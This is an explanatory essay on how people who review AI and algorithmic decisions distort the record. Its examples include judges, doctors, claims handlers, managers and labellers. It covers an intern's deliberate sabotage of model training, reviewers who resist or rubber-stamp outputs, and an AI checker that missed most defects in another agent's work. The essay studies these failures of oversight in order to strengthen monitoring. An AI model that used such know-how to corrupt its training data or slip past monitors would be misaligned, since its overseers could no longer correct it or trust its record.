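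Averaging ratings can tempt a labeller to exaggerate. Five handlers rate an output from 0 to 10. Four of them say 7, and the fifth thinks it deserves 5, which makes the average 6.6. If she says 0 instead, the average drops to 5.6, much closer to what she wanted. The agency could use the median, the middle rating, which is 7 whatever she does. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method no labeller can gain by cheating gives results that are, in the worst case, *k* times worse than the best possible, where *k* is the number of labellers. Three handlers who shared her motive could also still lower the median by giving false ratings.

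These mathematical results show what could happen, but not how often real labellers try it. A labeller who wanted to try would need some idea of how the engineers combine her ratings with everyone else's.

### The ByteDance intern

In at least one confirmed case, an insider deliberately damaged a model's training. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had fired an intern that August for maliciously interfering with training in a research project. It said the interference hadn't affected its commercial products or its large language models, and that online rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

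Some reports say the intern acted out of a grievance over how the team shared its computing resources. Fear of losing a job to AI doesn't seem to have been a motive, and the intern interfered with the training itself rather than giving false labels. The intern also had access that a claims handler never will. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, so an insider with that access can hope that colleagues will look for a technical fault first. A handler could falsify only her own ratings and corrections, which would do far less damage, but she could always say that she had honestly thought the AI was wrong.

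## Review decisions: overriding, approving and delaying

In a review step, the AI system proposes a decision and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. The organisation then treats the logged choice as evidence about the AI, counting an approval as a correct output and an override as an error. A claims handler who rejects a good recommendation therefore gives the AI a false label and also settles somebody's claim.

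A reviewer can go wrong by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. Suppose an agency's system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject 60 of the wrong recommendations and accept the other 40, an error rate of 40%. They also reject 90 of the 900 correct ones, an error rate of 10%. The agency's log records only the total of 150 overrides, so the agency can't calculate either error rate without finding out which recommendations were wrong.

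Sabotage raises the share of correct outputs handlers reject, and rubber-stamping raises the share of wrong ones they accept. Inexperience can raise both, so an agency that knew these rates would still have to find out why they were high.

A handler can also delay the decision, for example by asking for more documents or leaving the recommendation open. A claim still open at the end of the month doesn't count for or against the AI. If handlers mostly delay claims where they doubt the recommendation, the agency will judge the system on the claims where handlers readily agreed with it.

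### Courts and police departments

Many American courts give judges a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. For most of these scores, staff add up points for facts such as age and previous convictions rather than run a machine learning model. The judge still has the same job as the claims handler, but usually has much more freedom to disagree.

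In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin (2017) compared how court staff and online journalists responded to algorithms. The fieldwork covered four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, and five newsrooms in Paris and New York (Stanford News, *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, 2017). Managers in both fields liked to describe their organisations as data-driven, but their staff kept the algorithms at a distance through foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism. Some doubted the tools themselves, including a former prosecutor who preferred to look at what defendants had done because a score was "only as good as the input" and the input was controversial.

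*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) found similar resistance in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Police and legal staff dragged their feet and obscured data, which can mean manipulating a system's records until they are useless. They resented the software because they feared it would devalue their experience and help managers watch them. The evidence for these motives is fairly direct, since it comes from long observation and from what people told the researchers, but it doesn't show how many decisions each motive changed.

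Police officers faced direct pressure from managers to use the algorithms, whereas the legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Officers therefore have more reason than judges to disguise their disagreement, so the police department's records are probably the less reliable of the two. Brayne and Christin warn that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than removing it.

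Virginia's records show more precisely what judges did. In 2002, the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would ordinarily have gone to jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied how this changed sentencing.

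Defendants just below the cutoff are much like those just above it, so any difference in their sentences should come from the tool's recommendation. In Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft, those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The judges were clearly paying some attention to the recommendations, but they gave an alternative punishment to only 44% of the defendants for whom the tool recommended one.

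Among defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison than older ones. The tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. Among defendants with high scores, judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants from incarceration than white ones.

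The tool did not reduce incarceration or detectably improve public safety. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed it strictly, incarceration would have fallen overall, but young people would have received harsher sentences. The judges were trying to do something other than minimise reoffending, which explains much of the disappointing result that might otherwise be blamed on a weak algorithm or stubborn judges.

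Stevenson and Doleac inferred judges' motives from their decisions. They built their own measure of risk to test whether judges knew something about defendants that the official score did not capture, and found no sign that they did. Judges were more lenient to defendants who were young, female or unemployed, which is more consistent with mercy than with better forecasting. But some judges dismissed the score itself. In a separate survey, 38% said they relied mainly on judicial experience, and one Virginia judge said, "I also don't go to psychics."

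The official records contained little evidence of judges' motives. Judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but the recommendation only widened the range of sentences that complied, so a judge who ignored it and gave the usual sentence did not have to explain. Most convictions also followed guilty pleas, and the lawyers on both sides had often agreed on the sentence beforehand, so an apparent override by the judge may have been the result of their agreement.

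Judges in Pennsylvania had more mundane reasons for ignoring an instrument that the state introduced in 2020 to advise them when to seek more information about a defendant. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), and judges called the instrument "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised it, so Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms and fear of automation can't explain its failure.

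Earlier resistance had helped to make the tool useless. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission removed the most controversial features one by one, including the display of the risk score. Judges were left with a small box containing either "Additional Information" or "NA". Information about the tool was poorly communicated to them, and each county already had its own habits for ordering background reports on defendants. These explanations rest largely on the judges' own accounts. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached gave an interview, and those who did probably knew more than most about such tools.

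Those county habits would also make agreement hard to interpret. In counties where judges order a report on nearly everyone, they will appear to follow the advice to seek more information, even if none of them has looked at the box.

### Drug alerts and medical AI

Doctors often override software warnings about the drugs they prescribe. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and may interrupt with a warning, for example about an allergy. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

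Many of those overrides were good decisions. In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians in the outpatient practices of a large American medical centre overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers checked a sample of these overrides against the patients' records and judged 53% of the sample appropriate.

That average combines very different results. Clinicians overrode 77% of the allergy alerts and 78% of the alerts about patients' kidney function, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would think the two kinds of alert equally bad and might switch both off, even though doctors should have followed most of the kidney alerts they overrode.

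Poor alerts probably cause some of the bad overrides as well as the good ones. An old record may list an allergy that the patient doesn't have, or software may warn about two drugs that she has taken together for years. A doctor who dismisses dozens of such warnings a day can easily dismiss one that matters, a problem known as alert fatigue. In a 2018 study of intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug was about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

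Nanji's and Wong's teams judged from the medical records whether overrides were right, but they didn't observe the doctors' motives. The reasons that doctors select from a menu don't establish their motives either, because a doctor in a hurry may choose whichever option closes the window fastest. The studies show no sign that doctors were trying to make the software look bad, but they weren't designed to detect it.

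Most of these alerts follow fixed rules, but newer systems use language models to comment on a whole consultation. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues reported on a system that OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health had tested in 39,849 patient visits. The model read the clinician's notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at red warnings but could reject the advice. At first they finished more than a third of visits with a red warning outstanding. After Penda added coaching by colleagues and feedback on how they used the tool, that share fell to about a fifth.

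Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. This is better evidence than the falling share of rejected warnings, which could simply mean that staff had learned to keep the screen green. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but the comparison didn't depend on what the clinicians clicked.

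Other doctors relied too much on AI advice. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, and asked them for diagnoses. One group could consult correct advice from a language model, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, although everyone was free to disregard the model and nobody's job depended on agreeing with it. The researchers inferred from the answers that automation bias caused the difference.

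### Managers who overrule software

Companies can often estimate how much an override costs them. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could override the test's ratings by hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, which let the researchers compare hiring with and without it. According to an earlier version of the study, workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer.

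Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers who chose from similar groups of applicants, and found that those who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. If these managers had been acting on something valuable they noticed in interviews, their hires should have been at least as good as other managers' hires. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they knew more.

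That conclusion about motive is an inference from how long people stayed. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016) says managers may choose badly because they have poor judgement or because their preferences differ from the firm's. A manager might favour a friend's cousin or somebody who seems pleasant to work with, or she might resent a test that does part of her job. The record would show the same exception in each case.

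Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, measured how profits changed at a retailer of car spare parts when merchants could override software's recommendations about what to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% overall, but increased it for parts in the growth stage, when demand is still rising.

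The difference makes sense if the merchants' advantage was knowing things the software didn't. The software can predict demand for an old brake pad from years of sales, so a merchant who changes the order mostly adds random error. A newer part has a short sales history, and the merchant may have heard from local garages that they are starting to need it. This explanation is also inferred, since we can't tell from profits what a merchant was thinking. But it suggests that allowing overrides where the software has little sales history would be much better than banning them.

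Similar evidence comes from the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there, covering around 700,000 products, and found that some overrides improved the company's results while others harmed them. They could partly predict which overrides would do harm, so a company could block the ones predicted to be harmful and allow the rest.

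Removing people altogether also has risks. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing algorithms that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook was priced at $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost any employee would have overridden those prices. Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania likewise caught bad risk scores. An override rate of zero might therefore mean either that the software made no errors or that nobody was checking its output.

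### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes reject a good algorithm only because they have seen it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants made forecasts, such as predicting how well business students would do from their applications. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were, while others saw a person's, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's forecasts or on human judgement.

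Participants who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. This may be because people expect a machine to be consistent and so see an error as a permanent defect, but assume a person will learn from one.

The experiments are useful here because they exclude many other motives. The participants had no careers for the model to threaten and no employer to defy, and they gave up money by betting against it, so they weren't sabotaging it. A claims handler who rejects correct recommendations for a month after the system makes an absurd mistake may not be sabotaging it either. Her rejections will make the AI look worse, as a saboteur's would, but she would probably stop if somebody showed her how often it had been right.

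Not everyone is averse to advice from algorithms. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experts in the subject relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered. Organisations usually choose experts to oversee AI, and these overseers may be less willing than the public to rely on a sound system.

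Pruss adds that laboratory research on aversion has focused on individuals and algorithms and neglected the organisations in which people work. The Pennsylvania judges didn't need to see the tool make an error before ignoring it. A manager who finds a high override rate therefore has several innocent explanations to rule out before suspecting sabotage. The tool may be bad, the reviewer may have different aims or remember a mistake the tool made, or nobody may have explained the tool.

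### Why approving is often safer

Organisations often make it easier to agree with an AI system than to overrule it. If the benefits agency lets a handler approve a recommendation with one click but asks for a written explanation when she changes it, a busy handler will tend to approve recommendations she would otherwise question.

Blame can have an even stronger effect. If she approves a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, she can point out that the machine made it. If she overrides one that was right, the mistake is entirely hers. Say that her managers blame her four times as much for the second mistake as for the first, and that she thinks there is a probability *p* that the recommendation is wrong. Approving costs her *p* units of blame on average, and overriding costs 4(1 – *p*). Overriding is the safer choice for her only when

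*p* > 4(1 – *p*), which means *p* > 80%

A handler who is 70% sure that the AI is wrong would therefore protect herself by approving its decision. If she were blamed equally for wrongly approving and wrongly overriding, she would override whenever she thought the AI was more likely wrong than right.

The invented weights have some basis in how people assign fault. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73% did when the AI had found it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept an AI's finding even when she thinks it is a false alarm, because an unnecessary scan is less likely than a missed bleed to lead to a lawsuit.

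A recommendation can also free people to make decisions they had avoided for fear of blame. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, the public sees the mistake, but hardly anyone notices when a harmless defendant is kept in jail. Albright (2023) found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 50% in borderline cases. This is consistent with judges using the recommendation to protect their reputations. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar "political shield" in Virginia, where sentences for rape fell after the state adopted a separate score that could only authorise longer sentences.

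Both motives are inferred from decisions, though many of the Virginia judges did describe the uneven consequences when interviewed. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), judges from four large American courts described citing risk scores selectively, for example to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites the score only when it supports her will seem to agree with it more often than she does.

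Employers can use approval quotas to make reviewers follow an algorithm. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length that an algorithm had predicted. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. Under such a target, close agreement between the staff and the algorithm is not evidence that the predictions were right, because employees could lose their jobs for disagreeing.

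High volume can have the same result. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of software that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures. Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, however willing they are, so the lack of review can be explained without guessing at the doctors' attitude to the software.

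Reviewers of AI agents face this volume too, because an agent may ask its user for permission many times during one task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper based on other people's research, describes how users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may train systems on the resulting feedback. A tired user's approval could teach an agent to repeat an action the user never considered.

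Reviewers can lose interest even without heavy quotas. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a light load, but they still found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments made any difference.

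The tutors had some reason to doubt that their interventions mattered, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback first and used it to update the assistant only once. The researchers improved the interface so that tutors could filter conversations and share examples. The tutors liked both changes but were still unsure whether their interventions mattered. This motive is well documented, since the researchers attended weekly meetings and held workshops, though with only eight people. A claims handler who never learns what happened to her overrides could reasonably conclude that they are a waste of time, and start approving everything without objecting to the AI.

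## What combined records can and cannot show

A handler who approves everything lowers the agency's override rate, and a colleague who rejects good recommendations to discredit the system raises it. If both work in the same office, their effects partly cancel out. In a simple model, the overall rate can then look normal even when the handlers miss most of the AI's errors.

### The override rate of a mixed office

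Suppose every handler belongs to one of three groups. Honest handlers check each recommendation and reject it if they think it is wrong. Resisting handlers recognise errors equally well, but they also reject many sound recommendations on purpose. Rubber-stampers approve everything. The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | Override rate: the share of all recommendations that handlers reject |
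| h, r, c | Shares of recommendations that go to honest, resisting and rubber-stamping handlers, which add up to 1 |
| e | Share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong |
| s | Share of wrong recommendations that an honest or resisting handler rejects |
| f | Share of sound recommendations that an honest handler rejects by mistake |
| q | Share of sound recommendations that a resisting handler rejects |

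An honest handler can override in two ways. The recommendation may be wrong and she notices, which happens in a share es of her cases, or it may be sound and she rejects it by mistake, which happens in a share (1 − e)f. A resisting handler's rate is the same except that q replaces f. Rubber-stampers never override, so they add nothing. Weighting each group by its share of the work gives

V = h[es + (1 − e)f] + r[es + (1 − e)q]

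Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of recommendations are wrong (e) and that every handler overrides 80% of those (s). An honest handler also overrides 2% of the correct recommendations (f), while a resisting handler overrides 30% of them (q). The honest handler then overrides 4% + 1.9% = 5.9% of all recommendations, and the resisting handler overrides 4% + 28.5% = 32.5%. The table shows three offices that each review 10,000 recommendations, 500 of them wrong.

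| Who reviews | Override rate | Wrong recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.9% | 400 | 190 |
| 80% honest, 10% resisting, 10% rubber-stamping | 8.0% | 360 | 437 |
| 45% honest, 10% resisting, 45% rubber-stamping | 5.9% | 220 | 370 |

A monitor who assumes that everyone is honest, and knows s and f, can turn the equation round to estimate the AI's error rate:

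e = (V − f) / (s − f)

With an override rate of 8.0%, this gives about 7.7%. The AI appears to make half as many errors again as it really does.

The office with 45% rubber-stampers is more worrying because its override rate matches that of the all-honest office. The monitor would correctly conclude that the AI is wrong 5% of the time and would have no reason to look further. But the handlers let through 280 of the 500 wrong recommendations, or 56%, compared with 20% in the all-honest office. They also reject almost twice as many sound ones.

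An override rate of 5.9% is also compatible with very different AI systems. A system that never makes a mistake would produce it if about 14% of reviewers were resisting and the rest were honest. A system that is wrong 10% of the time would produce the same rate if 60% of reviewers were honest and 40% were rubber-stamping. The usage log isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because pressure to use the system can inflate its counts as well.

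### Too many unknowns

Medical statisticians already use the version of this equation that assumes all reviewers are honest. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* derives it to estimate how common schizophrenia is from imperfect diagnoses in administrative databases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to one AI model grading another's answers. Rearranged to solve for the true rate, the equation is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. The estimator works if someone has measured s and f separately. Once the equation also includes reviewers who resist or rubber-stamp, a single override rate depends on six unknowns: e, s, f, q and two of the three shares.

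A second opinion on every case adds information, but not enough to estimate how often each reviewer is wrong. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* counts five unknowns when two imperfect tests examine the same patients, and only three independent observations to estimate them from. A third test provides as many observations as unknowns. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study in Nairobi, used three for this reason, but it had to assume that the tests erred independently. That assumption was plausible because the tests looked for different signs of infection, but it isn't plausible for three handlers who share a grievance.

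Splitting the override rate by reviewer would help more. In the office with 45% rubber-stampers, individual rates would cluster around 0%, 5.9% and 32.5%, which the average conceals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. This is sound over hundreds of cases, but over 20 cases an honest handler with a rate of 5.9% has about a 30% chance of never overriding. The handler with the highest rate may just get the hardest claims. A rubber-stamper who knows about the check can also produce a 5.9% rate by rejecting every seventeenth claim without reading it.

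Many banks use statistical models to rate borrowers and let credit experts override the ratings. Most monitor how often this happens and act when the rate passes a set limit, according to *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012). Tasche suggests basing the limit on the errors expected even from a properly working model. If the override rate is higher, either the experts are overriding too much or the model is worse than expected, and the bank should act in both cases. If it is lower, the experts may be missing errors, or the model may be better than expected. Tasche therefore treats the figure only as an upper limit. No such limit could distinguish the all-honest office from the one with 45% rubber-stampers.

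Researchers sometimes count overrides as machine errors because they have no better measure. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) compares its medical alerts favourably with those of drug-safety software. The comparison explicitly assumes that published override rates are close to false-alert rates. Nanji's team judged nearly half of the overrides they sampled to be inappropriate, so this assumption could be badly wrong.

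A rate near zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI checker that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in another AI agent's work, and in one case reported none. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a weak checker does not show how many defects there are. The same would apply to a near-zero rate from human reviewers who approve work without properly checking it.

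### Why more reviewers may not help

An agency that doubts one handler's judgement can ask three and go with the majority. If each is wrong on 10% of claims and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same claim:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three err on the same claims, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, so the agency gains no accuracy by paying three people instead of one.

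Handlers who share a motive may still make different mistakes, and directed error does the most damage when the motive leads them to the same cases. Suppose three resisting handlers each reject 30% of sound recommendations at random. They will often outvote each other, so the majority rejects about 22%. But if all three reject the same 30%, because those are the complicated claims where their expertise is at stake, the majority also rejects 30%.

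*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an intermediate case, using ten AI models that judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation between any two models' errors was 0.206, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

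For these ten models, the result is about 3.5, so even a unanimous vote counted as only three or four independent opinions. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so with this correlation a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Human reviewers with a common grievance might err together more or less often than these models.

Whether extra reviewers help depends on how strong the shared influence is. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if the influence only adds noise, and each voter remains more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough majority still reaches the right answer. If the influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right on some cases, extra voters make the results on those cases worse. For example, if every handler has a 60% chance of rejecting a type of sound recommendation, a majority of three will reject it 65% of the time and a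 majority of 25 about 85% of the time. In the older research on crowds, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises it, combining judgements likewise helps only if individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated.

Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, and a larger group makes the wrong answer look more certain. Say a recommendation deserves 7 out of 10, handlers' individual errors are typically about 2 points in either direction, and all of them also rate it a point too low. A hundred handlers will give an average of about 6 with a margin of error of 0.4, so the agency will be wrongly confident that the score lies between 5.6 and 6.4. With only five handlers, the margin would have been wide enough to include 7. If only 20 of the hundred rated it a point too low, the average would be about 6.8, which is close enough for most purposes.

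Close agreement among reviewers can mean that they are right or that they share a bias. *JABER* (2026) describes a method for checking labels that updates the probability of each explanation as more judgements arrive. This is more cautious than counting votes, but the new judgements help only if some come from people or systems without the same bias.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The agency could ignore the handlers' opinions and check how each claim turned out, but the decision on a claim often determines whether anyone finds out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody can tell whether the judge was right to keep the others in jail.

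Medical researchers described a similar problem, verification bias, in the 1980s. If doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, a study limited to those patients can misjudge another test's accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites more recent work in which this restriction substantially biased estimates of AI models' performance.

At the benefits agency, auditors can later check whether someone who received housing benefit was entitled to it. They rarely find out whether someone who was refused was entitled to it, unless that person appeals. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 refusals and 100 are wrong. Honest handlers overturn 80 of the wrong ones, the agency pays, and audits confirm that these applicants qualified. If half the handlers start rubber-stamping the AI's recommendations, audits will confirm only 40 wrong ones. The AI will seem to make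 half as many wrong recommendations, when it still makes 100 and 40 more people are denied money they were owed.

Outcome data are less likely to expose resistance when a handler refuses valid claims than when a handler pays invalid ones, even though the refusals do more harm to claimants. If a handler pays claims that the AI rightly recommended refusing, the audits will show that those applicants didn't qualify, which is evidence in the AI's favour. Refusing claims that the AI rightly recommended approving creates no such evidence.

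Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution, called contraction, which uses the differences between decision-makers. If one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 80, researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the algorithm considers riskiest. They can then compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to return with how many of the stricter judge's 80 did. The outcomes are known because all of these people were released. A benefits agency could do something similar if it assigned claims at random and some handlers approved more than others. The method would still work if those handlers approved more claims because they resented the AI, since it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

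Other corrections fail more easily. Handlers may notice things that the file doesn't contain, such as an applicant's evident confusion about a question. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can then give only a range for how well an algorithm would do. Analysts also often give extra weight to the rare cases with known outcomes, so that they stand in for similar cases without them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this requires every kind of case to have some chance of appearing among the cases with known outcomes. If handlers never overturn a refusal for an applicant without a rental contract, analysts have no such cases to weight.

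How much staff trust an AI can also affect how quickly anyone notices that it has got worse. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated clinicians who ignored a model's predictions, clinicians who followed them in proportion to the risk, and clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. In one simulation, trust made little difference to when a monitor raised the alarm. In another, set among high-risk patients, more trust delayed the alarm substantially. Once a patient is treated, no one can observe what would have happened without treatment, so a model that doctors follow closely can become hard to check on the patients it flags.

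Companies can avoid much of this by randomizing which overrides take effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, did this at Zalando, which let them separate the helpful price changes from the harmful ones. Blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. An agency would find it much harder to justify randomly ignoring a handler's objection when somebody might then be unable to pay the rent.

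### When overrides become training labels

The distorted record misleads the people who read it, and it also affects the next version of the system if engineers train that version on handlers' final decisions.

In the all-honest office, handlers reject 190 sound recommendations and let 100 bad ones through, so 290 of the 10,000 final decisions (2.9%) are wrong, compared with 5% of the AI's recommendations. The error rate for final decisions is 5.8% in the office with 10% resisting and 10% rubber-stamping, and 6.5% in the one with 45% rubber-stamping. In both of these offices, the "corrected" labels are less accurate than the AI's original recommendations.

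The effect on the model depends on which claims get the false labels. If resisting handlers reject sound recommendations at random, almost no kind of claim will have mostly false labels, and those labels may act as noise in training. If the handlers instead concentrate on self-employed applicants, and most final decisions for that group become refusals, the next version learns to recommend refusal. The handlers then have nothing left to override, so the override rate falls, and the director may take this for progress and give the system more of the work. That gives the handlers a new reason to resist, and their next overrides become training data for the following version.

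The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recognises part of this risk. Its *Human review* tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, and warns that inappropriate actions by reviewers could corrupt an AI system. It gives "one rogue human reviewer" as an example of when to re-review decisions. One such reviewer in an office of forty would have little effect on most models. The greater danger is that many reviewers act on the same motive, and each of them may look ordinary beside the others.

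Reviewers can also corrupt a model without opposing it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI that recommends a drug for heart failure. Experienced doctors override the recommendation 15% of the time. Nurse practitioners early in their careers override it 80% of the time, because they have never started a patient on the drug and would rather refer the patient to a specialist. The pooled override rate is 55%. A system that learns from this rate treats the drug as a poor choice and stops recommending it, when the right response is to train the nurse practitioners. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

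Singh and colleagues would give more weight to overrides by clinicians who seem more capable, and judge capability partly by how well the model predicts each clinician's decisions. This should reduce the influence of a few resisting reviewers, because the model would fail to predict their rejections. But Singh and colleagues warn that if the most capable clinicians share a bias, the weighting amplifies it. Experts with wounded professional pride could share such a bias. A clinician who accepts every recommendation may also count as a reliable judge until there are enough patient outcomes to show otherwise. The framework came out of work at a company, Altitude, and Singh and colleagues have yet to report tests of its predictions.

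The same paper describes a problem that would be hard for an overseer to notice. Once the AI stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so no new data can show that dropping it was a mistake. Override rates stay low and the model appears stable, while some patients go without treatment they need.

Employers can learn from workers' departures from instructions when they have a separate measure of success. Packing workers at Alibaba's warehouses departed from an algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, distinguished cases where workers had information that the algorithm lacked from cases where they disliked its instructions or couldn't follow them exactly. Their new algorithm predicted when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instructions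 in advance. In a randomised experiment, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the packages it targeted. Packing time also fell by 4.5%, which is better evidence that the change was worthwhile, because switching could have fallen only because the new instructions matched what workers would have done anyway.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

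In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model. Retraining means choosing the settings that best fit the data produced under the previous version:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θ(current))

One of their examples, about a biased coin, can be applied to the benefits office. Without the AI, handlers approve 70% of claims with complete documents and 30% of the others. The AI learns these rates and displays them as each claim's chance of approval. Handlers lean slightly towards the outcome the display favours, and now approve 74% and 26%. After retraining, the AI displays 74% and 26%, and handlers move to 74.8% and 25.2%. The process settles at 75% and 25%. The AI's predictions then match its data exactly, though part of what it predicts is its own influence. If handlers leaned away from the favoured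 outcome just as strongly, the process would settle at about 67% and 33%, and the predictions would again match the data exactly. Neither result shows how many of the applicants were entitled to the money.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches one if the error measure is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to a wide class of algorithms that learn continuously. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes variants of retraining that avoid large changes between versions of the model. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable point end up at the model with the highest error.

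The theory also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever an organisation deploys it. Workers are unlikely to be that consistent. A handler who sees colleagues laid off in March may treat the same system differently in April, and an engineer who compares the two months would find that the data had changed even though the model was the same.

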